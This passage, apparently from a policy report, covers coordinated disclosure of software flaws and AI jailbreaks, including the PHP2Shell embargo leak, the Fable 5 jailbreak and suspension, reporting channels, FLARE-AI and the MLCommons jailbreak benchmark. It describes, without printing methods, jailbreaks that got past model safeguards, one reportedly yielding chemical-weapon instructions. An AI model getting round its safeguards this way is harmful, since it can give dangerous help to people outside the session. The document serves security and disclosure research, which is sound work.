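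The embargo ends with an advisory, a public notice of which versions are affected, how serious the flaw is and what users should do. Timing depends on severity. PHP left the fix for a related third flaw to a routine release because an attack needed "a very unlikely combination" of settings, according to Constantin (2026), in *PHP flags a third PHP2Shell flaw and skips the emergency fix*. An advisory can also omit details. When Bossuat, Loayza Meneses and colleagues at the firm Quarkslab published their earlier audit of PHP, they redacted two flaws that the maintainers had not finished fixing.

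If the vendor stalls, the finder can ask a coordinator such as CERT/CC for help, as it may know someone at the company who will answer. She can extend the deadline for a vendor that is making real progress. Otherwise she publishes when it expires, ideally with advice on how users can protect themselves without a patch.

### Why a deadline works

Arora, Telang and Xu (2008), in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, modeled the effect of a deadline. A public body sets the deadline, and the vendor then chooses when to release a patch. A faster patch costs the vendor more, because it must take engineers off other work. A slower one costs users more, because some attackers may find the flaw themselves before the deadline, and all of them can learn of it afterwards. The vendor bears only part of the users' losses, through lost sales and damage to its reputation. It therefore minimizes

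cost of the patch + (vendor's share × users' losses)

whereas society is best off when the cost of the patch plus all of the users' losses is as small as possible. A vendor left alone usually patches too late.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows how a deadline changes this. Suppose a patch delivered in *t* days costs the vendor 3,600 ÷ *t*. An unpatched flaw costs users 1 a day while it is secret and 4 a day once it is public, and the vendor bears a quarter of those losses.

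| Deadline | Patch arrives | Cost of patch | Users' losses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, flaw stays secret | Day 120 | 30 | 120 | 150 |
| 90 days | Day 90 | 40 | 90 | 130 |
| 60 days | Day 60 | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| 30 days | Day 60 | 60 | 150 | 210 |
| Publish at once | Day 60 | 60 | 240 | 300 |

With a deadline of 60 or 90 days, the vendor patches on the last day and nobody has to carry out the threat to publish. With a shorter deadline, the vendor still takes 60 days, because patching faster would cost it more than it would save, and users are exposed from the deadline until the patch. Publishing at once is the worst policy here, worse even than permanent secrecy. But if attackers are already exploiting the flaw widely, publication adds much less harm, which is the main argument for Project Zero's seven-day limit.

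The result assumes that the vendor believes the threat, suffers at least some of its users' losses, and can speed up the fix by spending more, which a handful of volunteers may not be able to do. It also assumes that the public body knows the costs well enough to choose a sensible deadline. The simplified version adds the assumptions that everyone installs the patch on the day it appears and that the patch works. The last assumption is doubtful for AI models, whose developers may have only partial fixes.

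Arora, Telang and Xu relaxed some of these assumptions. They found that giving the vendor more time does not always produce a better patch, and that a shorter deadline makes sense if some users can protect themselves without a patch. But a shorter deadline also exposes users who have no workaround, and may leave them worse off.

### Evidence from before AI-driven discovery

The main measurements of these effects come from a time when people found flaws by hand or with much simpler tools than today's AI models.

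*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang, 2010) tested whether publishing a flaw speeds up patching. It combined records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a public database, to compare vendors' behavior before and after a flaw became public. After disclosure, a vendor that had not yet patched was nearly two and a half times as likely to do so at any given moment. Vendors also patched severe flaws faster. Flaws were not chosen at random for disclosure, so part of the difference could reflect the kind of flaw that becomes public early.

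For *Before We Knew It* (2012), Bilge and Dumitraş searched antivirus data from 11 million computers for files that exploited a software flaw before it was publicly disclosed. They found 18 flaws exploited this way, 11 of which nobody had previously known to be under attack before disclosure. The attacks before disclosure lasted 312 days on average. After disclosure, the number of attacks rose by a factor of between 2 and 100,000.

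Most of the secret attacks hit very few computers, so even the alarming multiples in that range can start from a handful of cases. The sample also contains only flaws that attackers had already found, so it cannot show how often publication first alerts them to a flaw. Both sides in the older dispute can use the study, because secrecy had left some users under attack for most of a year and disclosure brought many more attackers.

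The value of an embargo also depends on how often someone else finds the same flaw. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), Ablon and Bogart of RAND analyzed a private group's data on more than 200 secret flaws with working exploits. They estimated that a flaw stayed secret for an average of 6.9 years after its discovery. Outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7% of a stockpile in a typical year and less than 1% in a typical 90 days. In *Taking Stock*, published the same year, Herr, Schneier and Morris counted duplicate reports among more than 4,300 flaws, mostly in browsers and Android. They estimated a much higher rate, with 15% to 20% of flaws found by someone else within a year and, for Android, 20% within 90 days.

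The two studies measured different things. The flaws in RAND's study came from people who had an incentive to choose ones that would last, and its method could not detect a rival who found a flaw and kept it secret. Herr and colleagues studied popular products in which many people were looking for flaws at once, often for rewards. A finder working on a heavily searched product should therefore give more weight to Herr and colleagues' higher figure. By that figure, someone else would find one Android flaw in five before a 90-day embargo ended.

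### The Vulnerabilities Equities Process

A government that finds a flaw may want to use it for spying, so it benefits when others are unlikely to find the same flaw. The United States uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, which dates from about 2010, to decide whether to disclose such a flaw. The White House published the current charter for the process in November 2017.

An agency that finds a flaw unknown to the public submits it to a review board. The board weighs four groups of interests:

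- defense, including how widely people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw and whether users would install a patch
- the flaw's value for intelligence, law enforcement and military operations
- the effect on American companies
- the effect on relations with other countries

Ten departments and agencies sit on the board, including Defense, Homeland Security, Justice, State, Treasury, Commerce and the CIA. The NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, runs the secretariat. Members vote if they cannot reach consensus, and an agency that objects can take the dispute to the National Security Council. The board can also choose an option between silence and disclosure, such as giving protective advice without revealing the flaw. Each year it reconsiders the flaws it has withheld.

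Critics often cite EternalBlue, an attack on Windows that the NSA reportedly used for more than five years. The agency told Microsoft about the flaw only after learning that someone had stolen the attack, a risk that a low average rate of rediscovery does not reduce. Microsoft issued a patch in March 2017, a group called the Shadow Brokers published the attack in April, and in May criminals used it in the WannaCry outbreak, which hit more than 200,000 computers.

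The charter's exceptions also let agencies keep a flaw out of the review if they bought it under a confidentiality agreement. In 2016 the FBI gave a similar reason for not submitting the method it had paid for to unlock an iPhone. Executive policy governs the process, so a president can change it without Congress. Outsiders can hardly check the results. The government reported disclosing 39 flaws in fiscal year 2023 but did not say how many it kept. Defenders of the process answer that intelligence agencies need to keep some flaws secret to do their work, and that publishing the totals would help adversaries. These arguments may justify hiding details of particular flaws, but they are weaker against an independent audit.

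### Whether embargoes still make sense

All these arrangements assume that flaws arrive slowly enough for people to handle them one at a time. OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) left disclosure timelines open-ended by default because the company expected its models to find more flaws, and more complex ones, that might take longer to fix. The company's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) still allows it to publish without the vendor's consent if, for example, attackers are exploiting the flaw, the vendor does not respond or the public interest requires it.

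In the deadline model, OpenAI has replaced a definite threat with a vague one, which a wealthy vendor could exploit. But a deadline only speeds up a fix if the vendor can work faster, and a volunteer with 50 reports waiting may already be working as fast as she can. A fixed deadline for vendors with paid security staff and a flexible one for small projects would fit the model better than a single rule for both.

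By contrast, some maintainers of open-source software want shorter embargoes or none. Jeremy Stanley helps lead the team that handles security reports for OpenStack, a cloud computing project. In April 2026 he wrote to oss-security, a public mailing list, about a flood of AI-assisted reports. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Stanley (2026) asked whether keeping embargoes short would reduce the risk of leaks and rediscovery. He was tempted to assume that if someone had found a flaw with a language model, others could easily find it too.

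OpenStack kept reports under embargo for at most 90 days. Stanley explained that the number of private reports was causing more accidental leaks, and that developers were also pasting embargoed material into public AI services to get help with fixes. If the project made reports public immediately, many more people could help. Colleagues had told him the embargoes were still worth keeping because new data took about six months to reach a public model, longer than any OpenStack embargo, and searching with AI still took time and money.

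Willy Tarreau (2026), a Linux developer, replied in the same thread that he increasingly treated AI-found flaws as already public. He thought embargoes now worked against security because they leave users exposed to anyone who happens to find the same problem. Renaud Allard (2026) answered that embargoes had always been a bad idea. By May, Alan Coopersmith (2026) could point to maintainers of the Linux kernel and of three widely used internet address servers who seemed to agree with Stanley's suspicion.

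Greg Dahlman (2026) objected that AI had lowered the cost of finding flaws more than the cost of fixing them. He argued that ending an embargo does not produce a patch and that constant emergencies slow developers down. He also distinguished a flaw that a small model finds on a home computer from one that costs Anthropic tens of thousands of dollars to find. Attackers could soon repeat the first search, but few could afford the second. A sensible rule would account for the cost of finding a flaw, although that cost falls with each new generation of models.

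Publishing flaws immediately may also discourage people from reporting them. A contributor posting as ROI AI (2026) had reported about a dozen issues to OpenStack and was dismayed when the project made a serious one public. The contributor would not have reported it had they known the project would do this.

Tarreau described a middle course in which he releases a fix immediately but leaves unnecessary details out of the public description. In an exchange with Greg Kroah-Hartman, another Linux developer, someone who builds on other projects' code complained that this makes important fixes easy to miss. Attackers who use AI to study every change may miss fewer of these fixes than defenders do.

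### The PHP leak

PHP's embargo held from August until October 20, two days before the planned release. At about 15:00 UTC that day, the flaws' official identifiers began to circulate online with the wrong release time and a severity score of 10.0 instead of 9.2. *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch* (Poireault, 2026) traces them to a post on the forum Hacker News. The person responsible later said they had not known about the restrictions, according to Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*.

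The post contained no technical details, but attackers could learn from it where to look. The Foundation released the fix a day earlier than planned. *A structural failure* (Constantin, 2026) explains that the Foundation did not release it immediately because distributors were still packaging it, and many users would have had no easy way to update.

Two more breaches followed. At about 20:00 UTC, Calif published a video of its attack by mistake, and copies spread even though it deleted the original. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, reports that the Foundation thought the video had sped up attempts to build an attack, though it saw no working attack that evening. Then Chainguard, a company that distributes secure versions of software, published patched copies more than six hours before the agreed time, which let anyone compare them with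 the old version to look for the flaw.

Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, argued that reports of attacks justified protecting customers early. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, judged that those reports did not hold up. However, Amazon recorded one attempted attack on October 17, four days before the patches, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). That gives Lorenc's argument some support, but by releasing the fix early on its own, Chainguard protected its customers and left everyone else exposed to attackers who could study the fix. An early release for everyone would have been fairer, and the PHP team had reserved the right to make one if it saw evidence of attacks.

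*PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that attack attempts multiplied soon after the official release. Governments and companies had taken hundreds of sites offline as a precaution. Whittaker (2026) concluded in *PHP had a rough week for security* that the embargo had largely worked, since the biggest hosting companies had their fixes in time and the mass break-ins he had expected did not follow. He also thought everyone had been lucky that the flaws were hard to exploit. Whoever attacked on October 17 had either stolen the details or found the flaw independently.

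This is only one case, but it suggests that the older rediscovery rates are now too low for software that people search with AI. The flaws had gone unexploited for more than a decade, and then Calif and OpenAI reported the same root cause within a day of each other. They were working in the same program with similar tools, so they were less independent than two strangers would be, but attackers can increasingly get similar tools.

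### A clearinghouse for AI-found flaws

The US government has tried to coordinate how the many reports of flaws are handled. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security", which put the Treasury Secretary in charge of a new clearinghouse for software flaws (Austin and Barsky, 2026, writing for the law firm Holland & Knight). According to another law firm, Pillsbury, the clearinghouse's tasks are to coordinate the search for flaws so that groups do not interfere with each other, confirm what they find, and decide which fixes should come first. AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure take part voluntarily.

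The White House launched the clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, in July. It coordinates repairs but does not order companies to make them, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). At the launch, officials had not said which agency would run it day to day or how it would protect sensitive data. Experts interviewed in Geller's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) considered the government's promises overblown but thought the program could help organizations decide what to patch first.

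A clearinghouse that removed duplicate and invalid reports would save maintainers much work, provided it also sent them people or money to write the fixes. But its list of confirmed, unpatched flaws would be extremely valuable to a thief. The order gives an advisory role to the NSA, which also runs the secretariat that handles the government's decisions about which flaws to keep secret. A finder would have good reason to ask, before sending in a report, whether the government may use the flaw while the vendor works on a patch.

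## Reporting and publishing jailbreaks

A disclosure deadline for software gives the vendor time to write a patch before the finder publishes. An AI developer that learns of a jailbreak can usually make the method less reliable but can seldom remove the underlying weakness, so someone who finds a jailbreak has to adapt the software rules. Many developers don't accept jailbreak reports, which often leaves the finder without a clear place to send one.

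### How a jailbreak differs from a software flaw

A language model may refuse a dangerous request nine times and answer it on the tenth, whereas a software flaw normally either exists in a given version or does not. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) points out that people expect such models to make some mistakes, so one bad answer rarely proves that anything needs fixing, although a few kinds of answer are unacceptable even once. A finder should therefore report how many times she tried the method, on how many kinds of request, and how often it worked. She can usually publish those figures long before the method, because they give an attacker nothing to copy.

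Fixes for jailbreaks are partial, and a stricter filter blocks more harmless requests as well as more attacks. If a new filter blocks 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent, an attacker who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting through at least once, unless the developer notices the failures and closes the account. If the same filter wrongly blocks 0.5% of ordinary coding requests and users send 10 million a day, 50,000 of them fail each day.

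An embargo on a jailbreak should last until tests show that the success rate of the method and its variations has fallen to an agreed level, not just until the developer announces a fix. A deadline is still useful, because a developer could otherwise keep testing indefinitely, but when it arrives the finder can simply publish a notice that the jailbreak exists. She has reason to withhold the exact wording for longer, since a close variation may still work.

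A fix on the developer's own servers reaches every user at once, so the finder doesn't need to allow the extra weeks that software users take to install a patch. This is a reason for a shorter embargo. But users can't see when the developer changes the model, and the finder may be unable to reproduce the jailbreak afterwards, so she should save dated records before she reports it. Records of a weapons jailbreak may contain dangerous answers, so she should keep only as many as she needs to prove the finding and redact the copies she sends.

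A jailbreak may work on several developers' models. Suppose three developers need 10, 20 and 60 days to respond. If the finder publishes on day 20, attackers can use the jailbreak on the third model for 40 days. She should tell all three at the same time and wait for the slowest to respond before publishing, as long as the wait is reasonable. This makes the embargo longer and means more people know about the jailbreak, which is how PHP's embargo leaked.

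A few weeks' private notice is worthwhile even if the developer has released the model's weights and cannot recall the copies, because the developer can improve its next model and companies that host the current one can add filters. Waiting longer will not fix the copies already released. A general warning helps people decide whether to use the model, but publishing the method would give attackers a tool that works on those copies permanently. The added harm may be small, since people with the weights can often train the safeguards away, but the public would also gain little from the method.

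### Where a finder can report

*Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025), by Piao, Li and Woods, covers 264 companies from nine categories of AI product that the market research firm Gartner tracks. They looked for each company's disclosure policy on its website, through search engines and on bug-reporting platforms, and followed changes up to August 2025. They found no public disclosure channel at 96 companies (36%), and only 48 (18%) mentioned AI security.

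The list includes many firms that sell data tools or build on other companies' models, so it makes the leading developers look harder to reach than they are. Among companies that provide models, 8% had no channel and 48% mentioned AI security. But only eleven policies said whether they accepted reports of jailbreaks, and three of those did. Nine of the ten policies that mentioned model extraction (copying a model's inner workings through its public interface) accepted reports of it. Piao and colleagues think this is probably because extraction threatens the company's own intellectual property.

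Google excluded jailbreaks because a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session" and because preventing jailbreaks completely may be infeasible. The first reason makes sense for most software, where a customer who breaks her own session harms nobody else, but less sense for a model that can give advice on weapons, because the victims would be outside the session. Google is probably right that no fix will be complete, but partial fixes can make attacks much more expensive, as the gap between $58 and $14,000 in FAR.AI's price estimates suggests. OpenAI and Meta gave similar reasons for excluding various AI problems. OpenAI wrote that some cannot be fixed directly, and Meta wrote that some cannot be reproduced consistently.

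Barton-Cooper and Gleave described the leading developers' channels as they stood in August 2026.

| Developer and subject | Where to report a jailbreak | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Reward program, for accepted applicants | Confidentiality agreement covers prompts, answers, findings and messages |
| Anthropic: the same weapons | Reward program, for accepted applicants | No disclosure without consent, even after a fix |
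| Anthropic: hacking with Fable 5 | HackerOne program, open to anyone | No confidentiality agreement and no payment; finders may publish once they agree on timing, and may tell other developers |
| Google DeepMind | Feedback buttons and a legal complaint form | No promise of action |
| SpaceXAI | A safety email address | Outside its reward program |
| Meta | No specific route | Outside its disclosure program, which covers conventional security |

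A confidentiality agreement can stop a finder from publishing before the developer has responded, which is a good reason to have one. An agreement that continues after the fix is harder to justify. A developer could argue that fixes are partial and that the method might still help an attacker. That would justify keeping the prompts secret, but not hiding that the jailbreak existed or how long it took to fix. Barton-Cooper and Gleave conclude that the agreements do more for the companies' reputations than for public safety. They also find it unclear whether a finder who has signed with one developer may warn another whose model has the same weakness.

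Developers grade the reports themselves, often by rules they don't publish. They have a motive to understate severity, because a serious jailbreak contradicts their claims about how well a model withstood testing. A finder who disagrees may have nobody to appeal to, and may not even get an answer. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent SpaceXAI's safety address a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

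Google has also defended its reliance on feedback inside its products by saying that fixing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute this because some defenses can block a whole class of jailbreaks given a few examples. They suspect that fear of lawsuits also plays a part. If a developer records a danger and fails to fix it, an injured person could later use that record to prove negligence. The motive is plausible, but they offer no evidence that it explains any particular company's silence. They also have a stake in the issue, since Barton-Cooper looks for jailbreaks and Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers and governments.

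Anthropic's rules are much more open for hacking than for weapons. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure, because the company opened the hacking program after the government forced Fable 5 off the market.

### The Fable 5 suspension

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of one model. Mythos 5 went to a small group of partners for defensive security work, and Fable 5 went to the public with filters that blocked many requests the company thought were probably harmless. Anthropic calls this extra blocking a safety margin. Someone who gets past the filters may reach only the low-risk work inside that margin, and the company believes that is all Amazon's researchers did.

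Amazon found its jailbreak within two days of the release. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, brought up the jailbreak on a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did that day, adding that other companies' models worried him too. Axios reports instead that Amazon called officials that night to share its report, so it is unclear whether Amazon set out to alert the government or its chief executive did so almost by chance. Kahn (2026) wrote in Fortune on June 15 that nobody had established when Amazon first contacted Anthropic. Whatever the exact time, Anthropic had at most two days to respond before the government knew, far less than the weeks that software vendors usually get.

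The officials who heard about the jailbreak were already uneasy about Anthropic. The company was suing the Pentagon over a contract. It had also widened access to Mythos, and officials suspected that one new recipient, a South Korean telecommunications firm, had ties to China. Herrera and Nolan cite a *Washington Post* report that the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

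People on the two sides disagree about what happened on Friday, June 12. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source familiar with Anthropic told Fortune that the demand came without warning. After the 90-minute ultimatum that afternoon, the company argued that the jailbreak was simple and that other models could do the same things. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a letter soon after 5 p.m. It required government approval before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model inside or outside the United States, and it threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic switched both models off that evening.

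David Sacks, a White House adviser on technology, gave the government's side on X the next day. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) quotes him as saying that a trusted partner had found a way around the safeguards separating Fable from the full hacking ability of Mythos, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Sacks said that the administration had acted "reluctantly" and would lift the order after a fix. A source told the news site Semafor that officials also suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that officials had not raised this when they discussed the jailbreak.

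Anthropic objected to recalling Fable 5, a product with hundreds of millions of users, over one narrow jailbreak. It then compared Fable 5 with weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and concluded that the jailbreak had unlocked nothing new. According to the newsletter Resilient Cyber, Amazon had found the same behavior in every leading model it tested, including its own. Both companies stood to gain from Fable 5's return, but anyone with the report and access to those models could repeat the comparison.

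These tests don't fully answer Sacks. Anthropic measured what the jailbreak had let Fable 5 do, while the officials seem to have worried about what the underlying model could do if its safeguards failed completely. An official told Axios that no other company's model was as dangerous as Mythos. By that reasoning, even a minor failure could be a warning of a worse one. That argument still depends on evidence that someone could extend Amazon's method to the more dangerous abilities, and none has become public.

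Katie Moussouris, the security expert to whom Anthropic showed the report, helped write the international standards for disclosing software flaws. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she explains that Amazon's researchers had used code with known or deliberately planted flaws. Finding these is weaker evidence of danger than finding new ones. She considered the model's work ordinary defense and thought that blocking it would make the model worse at repairing software. About 100 security professionals signed an open letter against the order, arguing that models like Mythos were very good at finding and exploiting flaws, but not uniquely good. Most of them had probably not read Amazon's report, so their letter is better evidence about the value of such models to defenders than about the jailbreak.

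Anthropic may have made the dispute worse by asking Moussouris for her opinion. Kahn relays an Axios report that the administration saw her as a "radical Democrat" and that choosing her inflamed tensions. The same opinion could have been more persuasive from a reviewer both sides had accepted in advance.

Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by Sunday, June 14, but talks broke off two days later. Negotiations resumed, and on June 26 the government let the company restore Mythos 5 to some US organizations. Meanwhile, Anthropic worked with officials on the new filter against Amazon's method. The company says researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If that account is accurate, the government's own testers did not share Sacks's alarm about the original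 safeguards.

The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30, after Anthropic agreed to a set of security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic promised to give government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, notify them quickly of significant jailbreaks, and provide them with computing power for joint research. Fable 5 returned the next day.

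### What telling the government achieved

The private report to government produced a fix in less than three weeks. It also led to Anthropic's open reporting program, its work on a severity scale and a standing arrangement for telling officials about jailbreaks. Anthropic might have done some of this anyway, but probably more slowly.

The direct gain in security looks small, because the filter blocks something that other models will still do. The disruption was large. Everyone lost Fable 5 for almost three weeks, and security teams that were using Mythos 5 to repair software lost it for two weeks or more. Resilient Cyber reports that business customers began moving to cheaper models with open weights, which no developer can filter or withdraw. Anthropic also acknowledges that the new filter stops more harmless coding requests, and Moussouris titled a later post "Fable 5 Is Back, But We're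 Still Slowing Down Defenders". She was wrong that nobody could block the technique, but right that blocking it would make the model less useful to defenders.

Moussouris publicly described the method to argue that it was harmless, and newspapers had repeated her description by June 15, two weeks before Anthropic announced the fix. If the government had been right about the danger, the dispute would have spread a serious jailbreak while people who used Mythos-level tools for defense were locked out of them.

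On the public evidence, this disclosure did more harm than good. Officials may have had secret evidence, for example about Chinese access to Mythos, that would change that judgment. In that case the jailbreak was only a small part of their reason for acting, and Amazon could hardly have predicted the result. The order may also have been unlawful. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI told Fortune that it was on "very shaky legal ground", because Congress had not written the export laws for models that people use over the internet.

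A finder in Amazon's position could make such an outcome less likely by giving officials the comparison with other models, the developer's reply and the date by which it expects to respond, though she cannot control what they do. CNAS lists measures between doing nothing and a complete withdrawal, such as fixing the one jailbreak, strengthening safeguards more broadly or limiting access to people whose identity the developer has checked. It argues that the government should match the measure to the risk, which would require officials to assess that risk before they act.

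### Better channels and protection for finders

The easiest improvements don't require a new institution. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to accept reports all year, publish their grading rules and let an independent expert hear appeals. Under their proposal, harmful answers and full prompts would stay confidential, but finders could describe their work in general terms after a fix or a deadline. Finders could also warn governments and other affected developers at any time. Anthropic's program for Fable 5 already allows much of this. Weapons jailbreaks require stricter secrecy about the method, but that doesn't justify forbidding a finder from telling a second developer.

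*Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* proposes a process for handling disagreements like the one between Anthropic and Sacks. A developer would state in advance what a model is for and what it should not do. Unexpected behavior outside those limits would count as a flaw. Automated checks would help reproduce reports, and an independent panel would settle disputes. Organizers tried a version at the DEF CON hacking conference in 2024, where participants had to support their reports with statistical evidence. For Fable 5, a panel could have decided whether Amazon's result fell within the safety margin, but it would have had to work very fast. A developer could also avoid unwelcome findings by promising little. Cattell and colleagues would partly address this by widening the limits to cover common uses the developer had not foreseen.

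Researchers who find jailbreaks also need legal protection. Testing for jailbreaks requires asking for forbidden answers, which usually breaks the developer's terms. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, argued that AI companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening to ban people who demonstrate flaws. A safe harbor is a promise not to punish research that follows stated rules. The US Justice Department similarly promised software researchers in 2022 that it would stop seeking charges over good-faith security research under the main anti-hacking law, according to CyberScoop. On January 20, 2026, HackerOne published a standard safe harbor that companies can adopt for AI testing.

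Piao and colleagues found safe harbor clauses in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI, compared with 18% of the rest. But these clauses may not protect people who look for jailbreaks if the policy excludes jailbreaks, and they don't bind prosecutors or other companies. Criminals who get caught could also abuse them by claiming to be doing research. To make this harder, a company could protect only people who report promptly, collect no more dangerous material than they need, and keep the method private for an agreed time. A criminal might meet one or two of these conditions by accident, but is unlikely to have reported the finding.

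### One report to several developers

Someone who finds a jailbreak that works on a dozen models may have to fill out a dozen forms to report it. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found that they asked for between 7 and 53 pieces of information. Three accepted anonymous reports. The researchers saw little evidence that developers shared reports with competitors, even when the same flaw plausibly affected the competitors' systems too. Many people who found flaws did not know the reporting channels existed, and some posted jailbreaks on social media instead.

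They then built a common form, FLARE-AI, with advice from 49 experts at 32 organizations. It has six required questions and up to 30 in all. The finder can download the report without leaving a copy on the website, or choose developers, government agencies and databases to receive it. If she reports illegal sexual images of children, the form directs her to the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence can be a crime.

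Someone who finds a jailbreak could report it to CERT/CC, which coordinates the disclosure of software flaws. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* explains that CERT/CC's staff will review each report and, if they think it is warranted, arrange disclosure with all the affected companies. They can also give the flaw a public identifier, so that businesses that use a model in their own products learn that the problem affects them. This would spare the finder most of the work and give her an ally if a developer ignored her.

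FLARE-AI was a demonstration when it launched on July 1, 2026. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) say in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that only a few organizations had agreed to receive reports from it. Longpre and colleagues had not yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster fixes. They also acknowledge several risks. Reports about unfixed flaws attract thieves, and although FLARE-AI doesn't store reports by default, every recipient has a copy. Small developers may lack the staff to connect to the system. Anonymous reporting protects finders from retaliation but makes it hard to ask them questions or check their claims. Using the form does not change a finder's legal liability.

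Barton-Cooper and Gleave go further and propose an independent clearinghouse for jailbreaks. It would verify the identity of people who report jailbreaks, grade every report by the same rules, tell all affected developers and relevant government bodies at once, and set a limited embargo. Afterwards it would help the finder publish, pay them a reward, and release figures on how many jailbreaks each model had and how long the fixes took. A clearinghouse could have repeated Anthropic's comparison with other models before anyone proposed an export ban.

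False and duplicate reports could overwhelm a jailbreak reporting system. Security researchers warned the makers of FLARE-AI that people would send the same jailbreak with slightly different wording. If 1,000 reports arrived in a month and each took an expert two hours, reviewing them would take 2,000 hours, or about 12 full-time experts. If software grouped the near-copies and left 200 reports, two or three experts could manage. But the software must not discard a variation that defeats the latest fix, and few people are qualified to judge whether an answer about a pathogen would help someone cause harm.

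Funding and liability are harder problems. Under the proposal, developers would pay the rewards, which would give them influence over the body that grades them. A fixed levy would be safer than voluntary contributions that a company could withdraw after a bad grade. A clearinghouse would also keep a dated record of what each developer knew. That record is one of the main benefits for the public, but a cautious company lawyer might advise against it. Developers may therefore stay away unless a law requires them to join or protects those that fix problems promptly.

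CNAS would give much of this work to CAISI and the NSA. Both could use secret intelligence and would not depend on developers for money. But the Fable 5 case gives finders and developers reason to fear what a government might do with a report, and the NSA has its own uses for a model with weak safeguards. An independent body that had to notify the government of severe cases would probably receive more reports than a government office.

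### Comparing models without publishing the prompts

Customers and governments also want to know which models resist jailbreaks best, and they can learn this without seeing any jailbreak. In 2026 MLCommons, a group of companies and universities that builds AI tests, released results for eight models with open weights. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, describe how it works. The testers wrote or chose 264 harmful requests, 24 for each of 11 subjects such as violent crime and weapons of mass harm. They put each request to every model directly, then again after altering it with known jailbreak methods, and scored the answers by the same rules. The result for each model is its resilience gap:

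resilience gap = share of safe answers to direct requests − share of safe answers under attack

On average, unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, a gap of 7.57 percentage points. All the models faced the same hidden requests, so readers can compare their gaps without knowing what the requests were. But they also need the original safety scores. If one model's safe answers fall from 98% to 90% and another's from 85% to 82%, the second has the smaller gap, 3 points against 8, but gives more unsafe answers in both conditions.

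MLCommons published its methods, scoring rules and measured error rates. It also published each model's overall grade and gap, and average results for each subject and broad type of attack. It withheld the altered requests, the code and the list of specific jailbreaks. Withholding them denies attackers a ready-made collection. It also keeps the test useful, because developers who had the requests could train their models to refuse only those. Approved auditors can see the withheld material under controlled conditions. JailbreakBench, an older test, does publish its jailbreaks so that anyone can repeat the work.

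For each kind of result, Maple and colleagues considered the worst realistic harm from publishing it and treated the decision as permanent. They expect never to publish individual models' results on weapons of mass harm. They had the same doubts about publishing results on child sexual exploitation, but child-safety experts told them that results for each model would help the organizations that respond to such abuse. MLCommons plans to release those results once it can give margins of error. For now it publishes no individual model's results by subject, because 24 requests are too few and its automated scorer still makes too many mistakes.

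Withholding the prompts makes some results hard to interpret. Three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than when asked directly. They may have resisted well, failed to understand the altered requests, or refused anything that looked like a jailbreak. The scorer may also have been wrong. An outside researcher would need the requests and answers to tell which explanation is right. MLCommons says one of its member organizations has reviewed the jailbreak code, but a review by someone with no stake in the results would be more convincing.

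Attackers can use even an overall grade to decide which model to choose. This matters more for these eight models than for one like Fable 5, because their developers cannot fix copies that people have already downloaded. The grades still help companies that have yet to choose a model or can add their own filters to the one they use.

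## Publishing dangerous research in the life sciences

In 2011 and 2012, life scientists argued publicly about whether to withhold details of two laboratories' work on the H5N1 bird flu virus. The laboratories had altered the virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers commonly use to study human flu.

### The first decision on the bird flu papers

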